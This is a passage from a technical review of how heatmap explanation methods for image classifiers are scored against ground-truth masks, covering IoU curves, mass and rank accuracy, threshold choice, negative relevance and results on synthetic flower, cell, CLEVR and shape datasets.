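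The comparison also leaves open whether the network reacted to the absence of one shape or the presence of another, since turning a square into a disk removes one and adds the other. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to explanations that swap content between images, and they illustrate the problem of absence with a small example. Their images contain 8 to 12 coloured pixels that aren't green, and images in one of the two classes also contain a green pixel. The network they trained computes its score for "no green" by adding up the response to red and blue pixels and subtracting the response to green. When they applied Integrated Gradients to an image without green, it highlighted the red and blue pixels. These raise the score but are present in both classes, and the heatmap doesn't show that green matters.

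Their remedy is to compute the explanation for a class on images from other classes. For example, when the network's score for "no green" is explained on an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative relevance value because it lowers the score. For Disc-B, this would mean explaining the score for "no disk" on an image that contains a disk. The mask is then the disk, which should get negative relevance if the network relies on the absence of disks. Standard Grad-CAM can't pass this test because it discards negative values. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative value can also be noise, so it doesn't alone prove that the network uses the absence of a feature.

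They also show why it is risky to look only at the class that an image belongs to. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign example had a colourful patch and no malignant example did. A common way to stop a network from using such a patch is to train it with a penalty on any relevance that falls on the patch. When they did this for the benign class, the share of relevance on the patch dropped from 40% to 8%, and the heatmaps looked much better. But when they put patches on malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% correctly. It had largely stopped treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still treated the patch's absence as a sign of a malignant one. Penalising the patch's relevance for the malignant class as well raised accuracy on the patched malignant lesions to 43%.

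## Scoring a heatmap against the known region

A heatmap can be scored by the share of its relevance that falls on a known patch. For the flower images, Oramas and colleagues instead keep the heatmap pixels above a threshold, measure how well these overlap with the ground-truth mask, and combine the results for many thresholds into one number.

### From heatmap to score

Suppose that a heatmap gives each pixel $p$ a relevance $R(p)$ that is never negative, and that $M$ is the mask. The score for one image takes five steps:

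1. Divide the heatmap by its highest value, so that the maximum becomes 1: $h(p) = R(p) / \max_q R(q)$.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and keep the pixels that reach it: $H_t = \{\,p : h(p) \geq t\,\}$.
3. Compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that $H_t$ and $M$ share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(t) = \frac{|H_t \cap M|}{|H_t \cup M|}$$

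4. Repeat this for $T$ evenly spaced thresholds and plot the IoU against the threshold.
5. Take the area under this curve. Since the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the area equals the average IoU:

$$A = \int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}(t)\,dt \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{IoU}(t_k)$$

The score of a method is the mean of $A$ over the test images, usually as a percentage.

Oramas and colleagues write only that they thresholded the heatmaps "at given values". They don't report the number of thresholds or how they normalised the heatmaps, so anyone repeating the test has to guess both. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, uses 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but does not divide the area under the curve by the width of this interval, so a perfect heatmap would score 0.90 instead of 1. Scores from the two papers are therefore not quite on the same scale.

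### A worked example

Take an image of 250 by 250 pixels, the size of the an8Flower crops, with a part that covers 6,250 pixels, or 10% of the image. Four simple heatmaps show how the score behaves:

- A constant heatmap has the same value everywhere. Every threshold keeps the whole image, so the IoU is always 6,250 / 62,500 and the score is 10.
- A perfect heatmap has only two values, 1 on the part and 0 elsewhere. Every threshold keeps exactly the part, and the score is 100.
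- An uneven heatmap is 0 outside the part, and its values on the part range evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold of $t$ keeps a fraction $1-t$ of the part, so the IoU falls in a straight line from 100% to 0, and the score is 50.
- A spilling heatmap has full strength on the part and on another 6,250 pixels around it. The IoU is 6,250 / 12,500 at every threshold, and the score is again 50.

The uneven heatmap never marks a wrong pixel, while half of what the spilling heatmap marks is wrong. The score can't tell them apart.

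For any heatmap that is 0 outside the part, the score has a simple meaning. It is the average value of $h$ on the part:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} h(p)$$

This makes the score depend on the scale of the values. Taking the square root of every value raises the uneven heatmap's score from 50 to 67, and squaring every value lowers it to 33. Neither operation changes how the pixels rank by relevance, so two research groups could get 33 and 67 for what is arguably the same explanation.

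Explanation methods differ in how their heatmap values are distributed. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) shows histograms of normalised heatmaps from several methods. For Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most values are close to zero, so most thresholds would remove them. For two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs), the values cluster around 0.5. These differences in distribution account for part of any gap in score between such methods.

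Dividing by the maximum also gives a single pixel a lot of influence. Suppose the perfect heatmap has one extra pixel outside the part, ten times as strong as the rest. After normalisation the part has a value of only 0.1, so nine tenths of the thresholds keep only the stray pixel. The score drops from 100 to 10, the same as for the constant heatmap. Capping the highest values before normalising would prevent this, but the choice of cap would then affect the score.

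### Large parts, small parts and thin parts

The constant heatmap scores the percentage of the image that the part covers, so it scores 2 on a part that covers 2% of the image and 40 on one that covers 40%. A score of 20 would therefore be ten times the constant heatmap's score for the small part, but only half its score for the large one. Random noise scores slightly lower than the constant heatmap, at about 8 in the worked example.

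Aksoy's results show that this matters in practice. They come from 500 photographs of outlined skin lesions, so they are weak evidence of which method is faithful, but they are useful for studying the score. The lesions that Aksoy classes as large cover at least 14% of the image, so a constant heatmap would score at least 0.13 on them. Integrated Gradients scored 0.087, and two of its variants scored 0.096 and 0.121. A constant heatmap is obviously not a better explanation than these, but it would score higher because it covers the whole lesion, whereas Integrated Gradients tends to produce scattered dots that cover little of it at any threshold.

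The size of the region can also change which of two methods does better. Grad-CAM scored 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones. Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.096 on both, so it did better than Grad-CAM only on small lesions.

Grad-CAM does badly on small regions at least partly because its grid is coarse. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a heatmap can't resolve anything finer than one grid cell, so the number of cells a target occupies limits the heatmap's precision, however good the weights are. Combining maps from layers with different resolutions raised the hit rate in the pointing game by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest.

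The same overshoot lowers the IoU more for a thin part than for a compact one. Suppose the cells are 16 pixels wide and a heatmap overshoots the part by half a cell, or 8 pixels, on every side. If the part in the worked example is a square flower about 79 pixels wide, the marked area grows to about 9,040 pixels and the IoU is 69%. If the part is a stem 10 pixels wide and 200 long, the marked area grows from 2,000 to 5,616 pixels and the IoU is 36%. A lower average score for the six stem classes of double-12c would therefore not show that a method explains stems less well.

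The edge of the mask matters for the same reason. Arras and colleagues shrank their masks to the network's input size and counted every pixel that the object even partly covered, which makes the masks slightly too large. An extra one-pixel border adds about 5% to the square flower's area but 21% to the stem's.

A score needs a baseline to mean much. One remedy is to report how far a method gets from the constant heatmap's score towards 100:

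$$S = \frac{A - A_{\text{const}}}{100 - A_{\text{const}}}$$

A score of 50 then becomes 44% for a part that covers 10% of the image and 17% for a part that covers 40%. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses a heatmap of random values as its uninformative baseline and also reports skill scores.

Constant and random heatmaps are easy to beat. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) also ranks an edge detector and a Gaussian map alongside real methods, because a good measure should place them near the bottom. The edge detector is a sensible choice, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found its output strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation, even though an edge detector does not use the network. For the flower images, I expect the hardest baseline to be one heatmap used for every image, the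 average of all the masks, which shows only the flower's usual position.

### Precision, recall and shares of relevance

Precision and recall separate the two faults that IoU mixes together. Precision is the fraction of the kept pixels that lie on the part, and recall is the fraction of the part that the threshold keeps:

$$P(t) = \frac{|H_t \cap M|}{|H_t|}, \qquad R(t) = \frac{|H_t \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

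The uneven heatmap has 100% precision at every threshold and an average recall of 50%, while the spilling heatmap has 100% recall at every threshold and an average precision of 50%. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, plot recall against precision for their two-level masks. They also use ROC curves, which plot recall against the fraction of the outside pixels that the threshold keeps. ROC curves penalise spilling only lightly when the part is small. The surplus of 6,250 pixels is only 11% of the pixels outside the part, so the area under the ROC curve is still 94%.

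Arras and colleagues avoid thresholds altogether. Their relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R(p)}{\sum_{p} R(p)}$$

Their relevance rank accuracy takes the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance, where $K = |M|$ is the size of the mask, and gives the fraction of them that lie inside it:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top}_K \cap M|}{|M|}$$

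The table gives all these measures for the worked example, in percent. Precision and recall are averages over all thresholds. Where pixels tie for a place among the top 6,250, rank accuracy is calculated as if the choice between them were random.

| Heatmap | Area under IoU curve | Precision | Recall | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
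| Random values from 0 to 1 | 8 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uneven, confined to the part | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Spilling, with an equal surplus | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Outline of a square part, 3 pixels wide | 15 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 22 |
| Perfect, plus one stray pixel ten times as strong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 on the part, 0.1 everywhere else | 91 | 91 | 100 | 53 | 100 |

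Mass accuracy does not penalise gaps inside the part. The outline alone gets a full score, and so would a single bright pixel on a petal. This is appropriate when a network decides by one corner of the flower, but it also benefits a method that only traces edges. A faint haze across the background, however, lowers the score sharply. A background value of 0.1 is hardly visible in a heatmap, but over 56,250 pixels it adds up to almost as much relevance as the part itself.

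Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels' values, so it is unaffected by the haze or by unevenness within the part, and stray pixels hardly change it. With 100 stray pixels ten times as strong as the part, mass accuracy falls to 86% and rank accuracy only to 98%. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did, which they attribute to its sensitivity to a few extreme values outside the object.

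They present both measures as free of IoU's bias towards heatmaps that cover the whole object. This is true of mass accuracy, but rank accuracy still has the bias, because it reaches 100% only if the top $K$ pixels are exactly the pixels of the mask. A rank accuracy of $r$ is equivalent to an IoU of $r/(2-r)$ at the threshold that keeps as many pixels as the mask contains. A heatmap that marks exactly one half of the flower and is 0 everywhere else has a mass accuracy of 100% but a rank accuracy of only about 53%.

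Methods such as LIME give every pixel in a patch the same value, which creates ties. A program that breaks ties by reading the image from the top left would favour parts near the top.

Both measures still need a baseline, since a constant heatmap scores 10% on each in the example. The target objects of Arras and colleagues cover 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, so a constant heatmap would score about 2.6% on their images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use a measure called localisation lift, on which chance equals 1. Dividing the mass accuracy by the part's share of the image also sets chance to 1. The spilling heatmap would then get a lift of 5, and the perfect one a lift of 10. But the highest possible lift depends on the size of the part, so lifts for flowers and stems aren't directly comparable either.

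All these measures can also give a method a low score because the network made a mistake. In one of Arras and colleagues' images, the question is what colour a rubber ball is, and the network answers "brown" when the ball is yellow. All eleven heatmaps highlight a brown cylinder instead of the ball and get a mass accuracy of 0, although they probably show correctly where the wrong answer came from. Arras and colleagues therefore score only images that the network classifies correctly. DFKI's survey page cites a recommendation to also require that the network is sufficiently confident.

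### Choosing a single threshold

Many researchers report the IoU at one threshold instead of the whole curve. In Aksoy's comparison of seven methods, LIME came fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its IoU was 15.65% at all three thresholds, as one would expect from a heatmap with practically two values, while the other methods lost overlap as the threshold rose. The IoU of XRAI, which assigns relevance to whole segments of the image, fell from 27.8% to 14.8%.

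Aksoy puts the effect of the threshold at more than 200 percentage points, but the figure is large because the IoUs are small. It compares the area under the curve with the IoU at single thresholds for Integrated Gradients, whose IoU fell from 9% to 2%. Integrated Gradients came last at all three thresholds. LIME rose from fourth to first, which is better evidence that a single threshold can mislead.

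Aksoy calls the area under the curve "threshold-free". It removes the choice of a single threshold, but it weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally, which is why taking a square root can change the score so much.

Another approach is to fix the number of pixels to keep. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) cuts Grad-CAM heatmaps at their median to compare two networks. If all the values differ, this keeps half the image. In the worked example that would be 31,250 pixels, and even a heatmap that ranked every pixel of the part above every other pixel would get an IoU of only 20%. If more than half the values are zero, the median is zero and the rule keeps every pixel with any relevance, so it can treat two similar heatmaps very differently.

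In *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas compared two ways of fixing the proportion. One computes a separate threshold for each heatmap from the distribution of its values. The other pools the values of a set of related heatmaps and derives one threshold for all of them. They tried ten proportions between 0.01 and 0.1 and found that the pooled threshold could give better overlap with the annotated parts.

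This is probably because a separate threshold keeps the same number of pixels in every image, whatever the size of the part. If it keeps 10% of the image, it can match the flower in the worked example exactly, but its IoU with the 2,000-pixel stem can't exceed 32%. A shared threshold keeps more pixels from a heatmap with a large bright area than from one with a thin bright line. A shared threshold works only if the heatmaps have comparable scales, so normalising each one separately could undo some of the benefit.

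The best proportion varied a lot. On a VGG-19 network, the 2019 method of Oramas and colleagues did best at 0.01 for photographs of faces and 0.07 for birds. On a ResNet-50 network, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, did best at 0.09 for faces and 0.01 for birds. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas then compared the methods, each at its own best proportion. This is fair in that it doesn't penalise any method for an unsuitable threshold, but it shows what a method can achieve when someone already has the masks, which a user who wants to explain a new photograph doesn't have.

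### Negative relevance

Many methods also produce negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Masks have no sign, so the test designer has to decide how to handle negative values. *Explainability in AI Based Applications* (2024) sets them to zero before thresholding. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) illustrates heatmaps with absolute gradient values, which treats evidence for and against the class alike.

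Suppose the relevance in the worked example is +1 on the part, −1 on another region of the same size, and 0 elsewhere. Setting negative values to zero leaves the perfect heatmap, with a score of 100. Taking absolute values makes both regions equally bright, so the score is 50.

Some programs do neither and simply rescale the heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$h(p) = \frac{R(p) - \min_q R(q)}{\max_q R(q) - \min_q R(q)}$$

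The irrelevant background then has a value of 0.5. Thresholds up to 0.5 keep everything except the negative region, with an IoU of 11%, while higher thresholds keep exactly the distinguishing part. The score is 56, and the mass accuracy is only 20% because the background now holds most of the relevance. This may also explain why the LRP histograms in the plant disease study cluster around 0.5, since zero maps to 0.5 when the strongest positive and negative values are about equal in size.

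Whether taking absolute values is a mistake depends on what the heatmap should explain. If an image shows a red flower and the question is why the network gave "blue" a low score, a good explanation puts negative relevance on the flower. Setting negative values to zero then leaves an empty heatmap, whereas taking absolute values marks the flower and gives a score of 100. If the question is why the network chose "red", taking absolute values may add regions that were evidence for another class.

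Colour makes the problem worse because a heatmap often starts with three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Suppose the score for "red" has gradients of +1, −0.5 and −0.5 with respect to a pixel's red, green and blue values. These sum to 0, so adding up the channels makes the flower disappear from the heatmap, while adding up their absolute values gives 2. On a dataset whose classes differ by colour, the choice of how to combine the channels could decide whether a gradient method seems to work.

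Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels, four of which set negative values to zero first, and reported each method with the combination that gave it the best result. For rank accuracy, the largest absolute value among the channels was best for every method that needed this step. For mass accuracy, sums of squares did best, because squaring suppresses weak values. In the example with a background of 0.1, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 53% to 92% without changing the pixels' ranking.

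In some methods, the sign of a heatmap value has no meaning. PCG-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights the activation maps by a principal direction of the gradients, which is defined only up to its sign, so the computation could also return the same heatmap with positive and negative values swapped. PCG-CAM therefore takes absolute values. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues cite a test by its developers in which the average IoU fell from 47.6% to 10.2% without this step.

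## Which methods found the right region

Oramas and colleagues published the first scores on an8Flower in 2019, comparing seven heatmap methods. Their own method came first on both variants, by little more than one point. Three other groups have since tested explanation methods on different kinds of synthetic images, and their rankings only partly agree.

### Seven heatmaps of one plant

The method of Oramas and colleagues rests on the assumption that only a few of a network's filters matter for any one class. It finds those filters after training and then traces them back to the pixels:

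1. Pass every training image through the network and record one number per filter, the overall strength of its response.
2. For each class, fit a linear model that predicts from these numbers whether an image belongs to the class. Limit the total size of the model's weights, so that most of them become zero. The filters that keep a weight are the selected ones.
3. For a new image, multiply each selected filter's weight for the predicted class by its response, and take the filters with the largest products.
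4. Run guided backpropagation from these filters back to the image.

With the responses in a matrix $X$ (one column per image), the class labels in $L$ and one column of weights $w_j$ per class in $W$, the second step solves

$$\min_W \lVert X^\top W - L^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } j$$

A smaller $\mu$ leaves fewer filters. On digits and photographs, the procedure kept between 46 and 248 filters per dataset.

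Many layers move their filters across the input in steps of two or more pixels (the stride), and reversing such a layer leaves a grid pattern in the heatmap. To correct this in the fourth step, Oramas and colleagues set the stride to 1 on the way back and enlarge the incoming signal to fit. For example, a layer with filters 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2 turns an input 101 pixels wide into an output 50 pixels wide. With a stride of 1, the output would be 99 pixels wide, so they stretch the signal from 50 to 99 pixels before sending it back.

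The table gives the area under the IoU curve in percent, with the spread over five folds. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each neuron separately. The guided versions multiply each pixel of the coarse heatmap by the matching pixel of a heatmap from guided backpropagation.

| Method | Score, single-6c | Score, double-12c | Spread (±), single-6c | Spread (±), double-12c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
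| Upsampled activations, selected filters | 16.8 | 16.1 | 2.63 | 1.30 |
| Deconvolution with guided backpropagation, selected filters | 21.3 | 21.9 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Oramas and colleagues | 22.5 | 23.2 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

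The first two rows use the same selected filters as the last, so the lead of 1.2 points on single-6c and 1.3 on double-12c comes only from repairing the grid pattern. If the spreads are standard deviations and the folds were independent, the standard error of the difference on single-6c would be about 0.5 points, and the lead would be 2.4 standard errors. But the folds share most of their training images and probably all of their viewpoints, so the true uncertainty is larger. The repair probably helps on this plant, since the lead is nearly the same on both variants, but the gain is small. In a separate test on covered-up images, prediction confidence differed by an average of 2% between the repaired and unrepaired heatmaps.

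The table contains no separate test of the filter selection, which would need a row for guided backpropagation started from the class score or from randomly chosen filters. The closest comparison is with Guided Grad-CAM, which also uses guided backpropagation but starts from the class score. The unrepaired version with selected filters scores 1.4 points higher than Guided Grad-CAM on single-6c and 2.5 points higher on double-12c. Oramas and colleagues observe that their heatmaps fill evenly coloured regions, whereas guided backpropagation is known for tracing edges, and they attribute the difference to the selected filters. That is plausible, but Guided Grad-CAM also multiplies its result by a coarse heatmap, which could account for some of the gap.

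All seven scores are low. The results include no constant heatmap as a baseline, and Oramas and colleagues don't give the average size of the masks. If the flower covered 15% of the image, a constant heatmap would score 15 on single-6c, about level with Grad-CAM++.

The largest differences are between coarse and fine heatmaps. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation raised its score by 2.4 points on single-6c and by 4.6 on double-12c. Grad-CAM alone scored 2.7 points lower on double-12c than on single-6c, while the fine-grained methods hardly changed or improved slightly. A coarse grid would be expected to have this effect, because it loses more overlap on the narrow stem than on the flower. Separate scores for the flower and stem classes would show whether this explanation is right, but Oramas and colleagues report only the average.

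They acknowledge that their method, unlike the other published methods, needs an additional training step and a value for $\mu$. They also designed the benchmark and ran it on a single small network. None of the three later tests includes their method, so those tests can't independently confirm its lead.

### Cells with a distinguishing part

Tjoa and Guan (2020) generated images of simple cells in ten classes. Three classes contain circular cells that are plain, crossed by a bar, or marked with a plus sign. Three contain rectangular cells that differ only in the main colour of the border, much like the flowers of single-6c. Three more contain circular cells with one, three or eight tails, and the last class has no cell. The images have three types of background.

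Tjoa and Guan's two-level masks mark the border of a rectangular cell as the distinguishing feature and the inside as only "localisation". They admit that there may be no single unambiguous way to draw such masks. The plain circular cell is a difficult case because it differs from the next class by having no bar, yet the generating code marks its border as the distinguishing feature.

The researchers fine-tuned five copies each of three networks on 6,400 images. Average accuracy was 95.1% for ResNet34, 98.0% for AlexNet and 98.6% for VGG. They used eight methods to produce heatmaps for 1,600 new images. To score a heatmap, they added up its colour channels, divided by the largest absolute value, and sorted the pixels into strongly positive, moderately positive, near-zero and two negative bands. A pixel counted as a hit only if it was on the border and strongly positive, or inside the cell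 and moderately positive. The thresholds started at 0.3 and 0.5 and moved down in small steps.

It is odd to require an explanation to highlight the blank pixels inside a cell as well as its coloured border. Suppose a heatmap marks only the border, at full strength, and the border makes up a quarter of the cell. The equivalent heatmap on single-6c would be perfect, but here it has 100% precision and only 25% recall, because every blank pixel inside the cell counts as a miss. Also, no heatmap can score a hit on an image without a cell. If the averages include these images, as the description implies, even perfect heatmaps could not exceed about 90%.

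In Tjoa and Guan's plots, recall was generally low, partly because most methods left the inside of the cell blank. The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest recall because of a halo of high values around and across the cell. Deconvolution had fairly high recall but low precision, because it covered the image with a grid of spots. It had the steepest ROC curve, which Tjoa and Guan call misleading because the curve starts with many false positives. Guided Grad-CAM and several other methods mostly traced the edges of the border.

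Some of these results may come from the way the colour channels were combined. For a cell with a red border, Guided Grad-CAM gave positive values in the red channel and negative values in the green and blue ones. These values make sense as an explanation of "red border" when the channels are read separately, but they partly cancel when added together. DeepLift, which passes differences from a reference image back through the network, often put negative values on the parts that distinguish the cell. Tjoa and Guan judge from the pictures that DeepLift's recall would be much better with absolute values.

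The deeper networks also gave sparser heatmaps, which were densest for AlexNet, sparser for VGG and sparsest for ResNet. To test whether depth was the cause, Tjoa and Guan added between one and eight convolutional layers to AlexNet, but they found no clear trend. Image size may play a part, since ResNet received images 512 pixels wide and the other two networks received images 224 pixels wide.

In the version accepted by a journal in 2022, Tjoa and Guan added their own heatmap method, mabCAM. It works somewhat like semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, and they designed it to be compatible with their masks. A good score for mabCAM on this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on others.

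### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues tested explanation methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of balls, cubes and cylinders. The scenes come from CLEVR, an image and question generator that other researchers built to test visual reasoning. Each question is also a small program, such as "find the tiny objects, keep the cyan ones, keep the spheres, report the material". Running the program on the list of objects gives the right answer and the object it depends on. A second rendering, without lights and with a unique colour for each object, gives the objects' outlines.

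The network, a Relation Network, correctly answered 98.2% of about 40,000 simple questions that each concern exactly one object. It processes the image with four convolutional layers and the question with a separate module, then uses the question to compare every pair of positions in the last activation maps.

The next table shows the average mass accuracy (the share of relevance on the target) and rank accuracy (the share of the top-ranked pixels on the target), in percent. The last two columns include only targets that cover at least 1,000 of an image's 16,384 pixels.

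| Method | Mass, all | Rank, all | Mass, large | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85 | 72 | 91 | 73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 80 | 69 | 88 | 73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 53 | 80 | 65 |
| SmoothGrad | 60 | 49 | 80 | 58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58 | 53 | 76 | 63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58 | 52 | 83 | 68 |
| VarGrad | 58 | 46 | 80 | 64 |
| Gradient | 49 | 34 | 82 | 55 |
| Gradient × Input | 43 | 31 | 77 | 52 |
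| Deconvolution | 18 | 21 | 42 | 37 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 17 | 29 | 55 |

The two best-performing methods, Excitation Backprop and a version of LRP, are nearly the same. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP with a rule in every layer that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. This version of LRP uses the same rule everywhere except at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance across those copies.

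Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself, so the table shows each method's best-case result. Integrated Gradients scored 71% with the average image colour as its baseline but only 27%, below Gradient × Input, with the black baseline its inventors chose. CLEVR scenes have a grey background, which differs from black at every pixel, so with a black baseline the method can assign relevance all across the background. SmoothGrad would lose at least 10 points with the settings its inventors recommend. LRP did very poorly with one of its other standard rules in all layers. A user with a new network and no masks can't score these settings to choose between them.

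Samek, one of the three researchers, developed LRP with Klaus-Robert Müller, so he has a personal stake in the result. BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute, quotes him as very happy that LRP was among the best methods. The data and code are public, which makes the result easier to check than most. LRP also led on the complex questions, for which nobody had tuned it.

Several objects can matter in these questions, and the right mask is debatable, so Arras and colleagues scored each heatmap against several masks. The strictest contains only the objects that the question singles out, such as "the grey cube". A looser one adds every object that the program handled to reach the answer. LRP led Integrated Gradients by 82% to 67% on the strict mask and by 91% to 87% on the looser one, but trailed by one percentage point when the mask covered all the objects in the scene. The two methods therefore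 differ mainly in how much relevance they give to objects that play a minor role or none. The size of LRP's lead depends on whether the network really ignores those objects.

Arras and colleagues also checked whether the target object alone is a fair mask. A network might use an object's shadow, which the masks leave out, to identify its shape, but only the object itself shows its colour. When they used only questions about colour, the scores of the best methods barely changed (LRP rose from 85% to 87%), which supports using the masks for the other questions too.

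### Why Grad-CAM came last

Grad-CAM put only 9% of its relevance on the target. Its median rank accuracy was 1%, so in a typical image almost none of its brightest pixels fell on the object. Arras and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over all positions, and two features of this network probably made the result worse.

One reason for Grad-CAM's low rank accuracy is its coarse resolution. The four convolutional layers each have a stride of 2 and no padding, so an image 128 pixels wide shrinks to 63, 31, 15 and then 7. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers about 330 pixels of the image, while small target objects cover 189 on average. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 17% to 55%, level with the gradient and ahead of Gradient × Input.

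The Relation Network combines the question with the image only after the last convolutional layer, so the activation maps are identical for every question about a scene. Grad-CAM can adapt to the question only by changing the weights of the 24 maps. If two objects both activate the map for "metal", no set of weights can separate them by position. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary classifier with one object per image, so Grad-CAM would probably do better than 9% on a single flower.

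*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had found that guided backpropagation failed its test because the heatmap hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights, while Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Arras and colleagues report almost exactly the reverse, and they suspect that the scrambled networks are too far removed from the real prediction task.

Guided backpropagation may well be insensitive to the class in a classifier but sensitive to the question in a Relation Network. On CLEVR scenes, it placed 72% of its relevance on objects and 58% on the target, so about four fifths of the relevance on objects fell on the right one. An edge detector would also put its relevance on the objects, because the background is plain, but it would spread that relevance over all of them, and the target makes up only about 16% of their total area. Guided backpropagation must therefore have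 responded to the question. The question changes which units are active in the Relation Network's later layers, and the backward signal follows the active units. In a classifier, the layers process an image the same way whichever class the heatmap is meant to explain, so the method has little information to distinguish the classes.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues (May 2026) used synthetic images to find out which of the measures that work without a mask can be trusted on photographs. Their six classes of shapes vary in colour, size, rotation and position, and the training and test images have different backgrounds. They trained ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny, and ran ten explanation methods on each. They compared the heatmaps with the masks by cosine similarity, which treats each as a long list of numbers, or vector, and measures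 how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

Cosine similarity penalises spilling more than gaps. In the worked example from the previous section, the uneven heatmap gets 0.87 and the spilling one 0.71, although both have an area of 50 under the IoU curve.

They then calculated how well each measure agreed with this similarity. Average Drop did worst. The best was their own measure, ARCC, which combines three others:

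$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the heatmap stays the same after the image is multiplied by it, and Complexity is the share of the image that the heatmap marks. A low value in any of the three terms lowers the result. The Complexity term rewards compact heatmaps, which suits a dataset with many small shapes. ARCC might agree less with the masks if the shapes filled half the image.

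Domeniconi and colleagues publish these correlations but not the cosine similarity of each explanation method, so the study doesn't show which method found the shapes. It ranks the methods only by ARCC, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These scores are indirect evidence, but they are useful for seeing how much a ranking depends on the network:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
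|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

DeepLift was the best of the ten methods on VGG11 and the worst on Swin-Tiny. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM with a separate weight for each position, ranked in the lower half on VGG11 but first on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The results for the Grad-CAM family come from the end of the networks' shallowest stage, where the grid is fine but the heatmaps are noisy. They therefore don't show how Grad-CAM++ performs in normal use.

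The study also introduces RefineCAM, which multiplies the heatmap from a shallow layer by those from all the selected deeper layers, so that only pixels with high values in every layer stay bright. It raised Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, and it made Guided Grad-CAM worse on all four networks. A product of several heatmaps is more compact than any one of them, and ARCC directly rewards compactness.

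### Comparing the rankings

Only Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM have published scores against masks on both the flowers and the CLEVR scenes. Guided Grad-CAM scores higher on both, but its lead is much larger on CLEVR (58 to 9 in mass accuracy) than on the single-6c flowers (19.9 to 17.5). Much of this difference comes from the size of the target and the choice of score. On large CLEVR objects, measured by rank accuracy, the gap shrinks to 68 to 55. It seems safe to conclude that a coarse heatmap such as Grad-CAM's scores lower than a fine one when the part is small or thin. It is less clear how a coarse heatmap would score on a part that fills several grid cells, though Grad-CAM's high hit rate in the pointing game on photographs suggests that it can do well.

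Deconvolution did badly on both the cells and the CLEVR scenes, and on the cells it produced a visible grid of spots. The method in the second row of the flower table scored well, but its backward pass is guided backpropagation starting from selected filters, not plain deconvolution as the row's name suggests.

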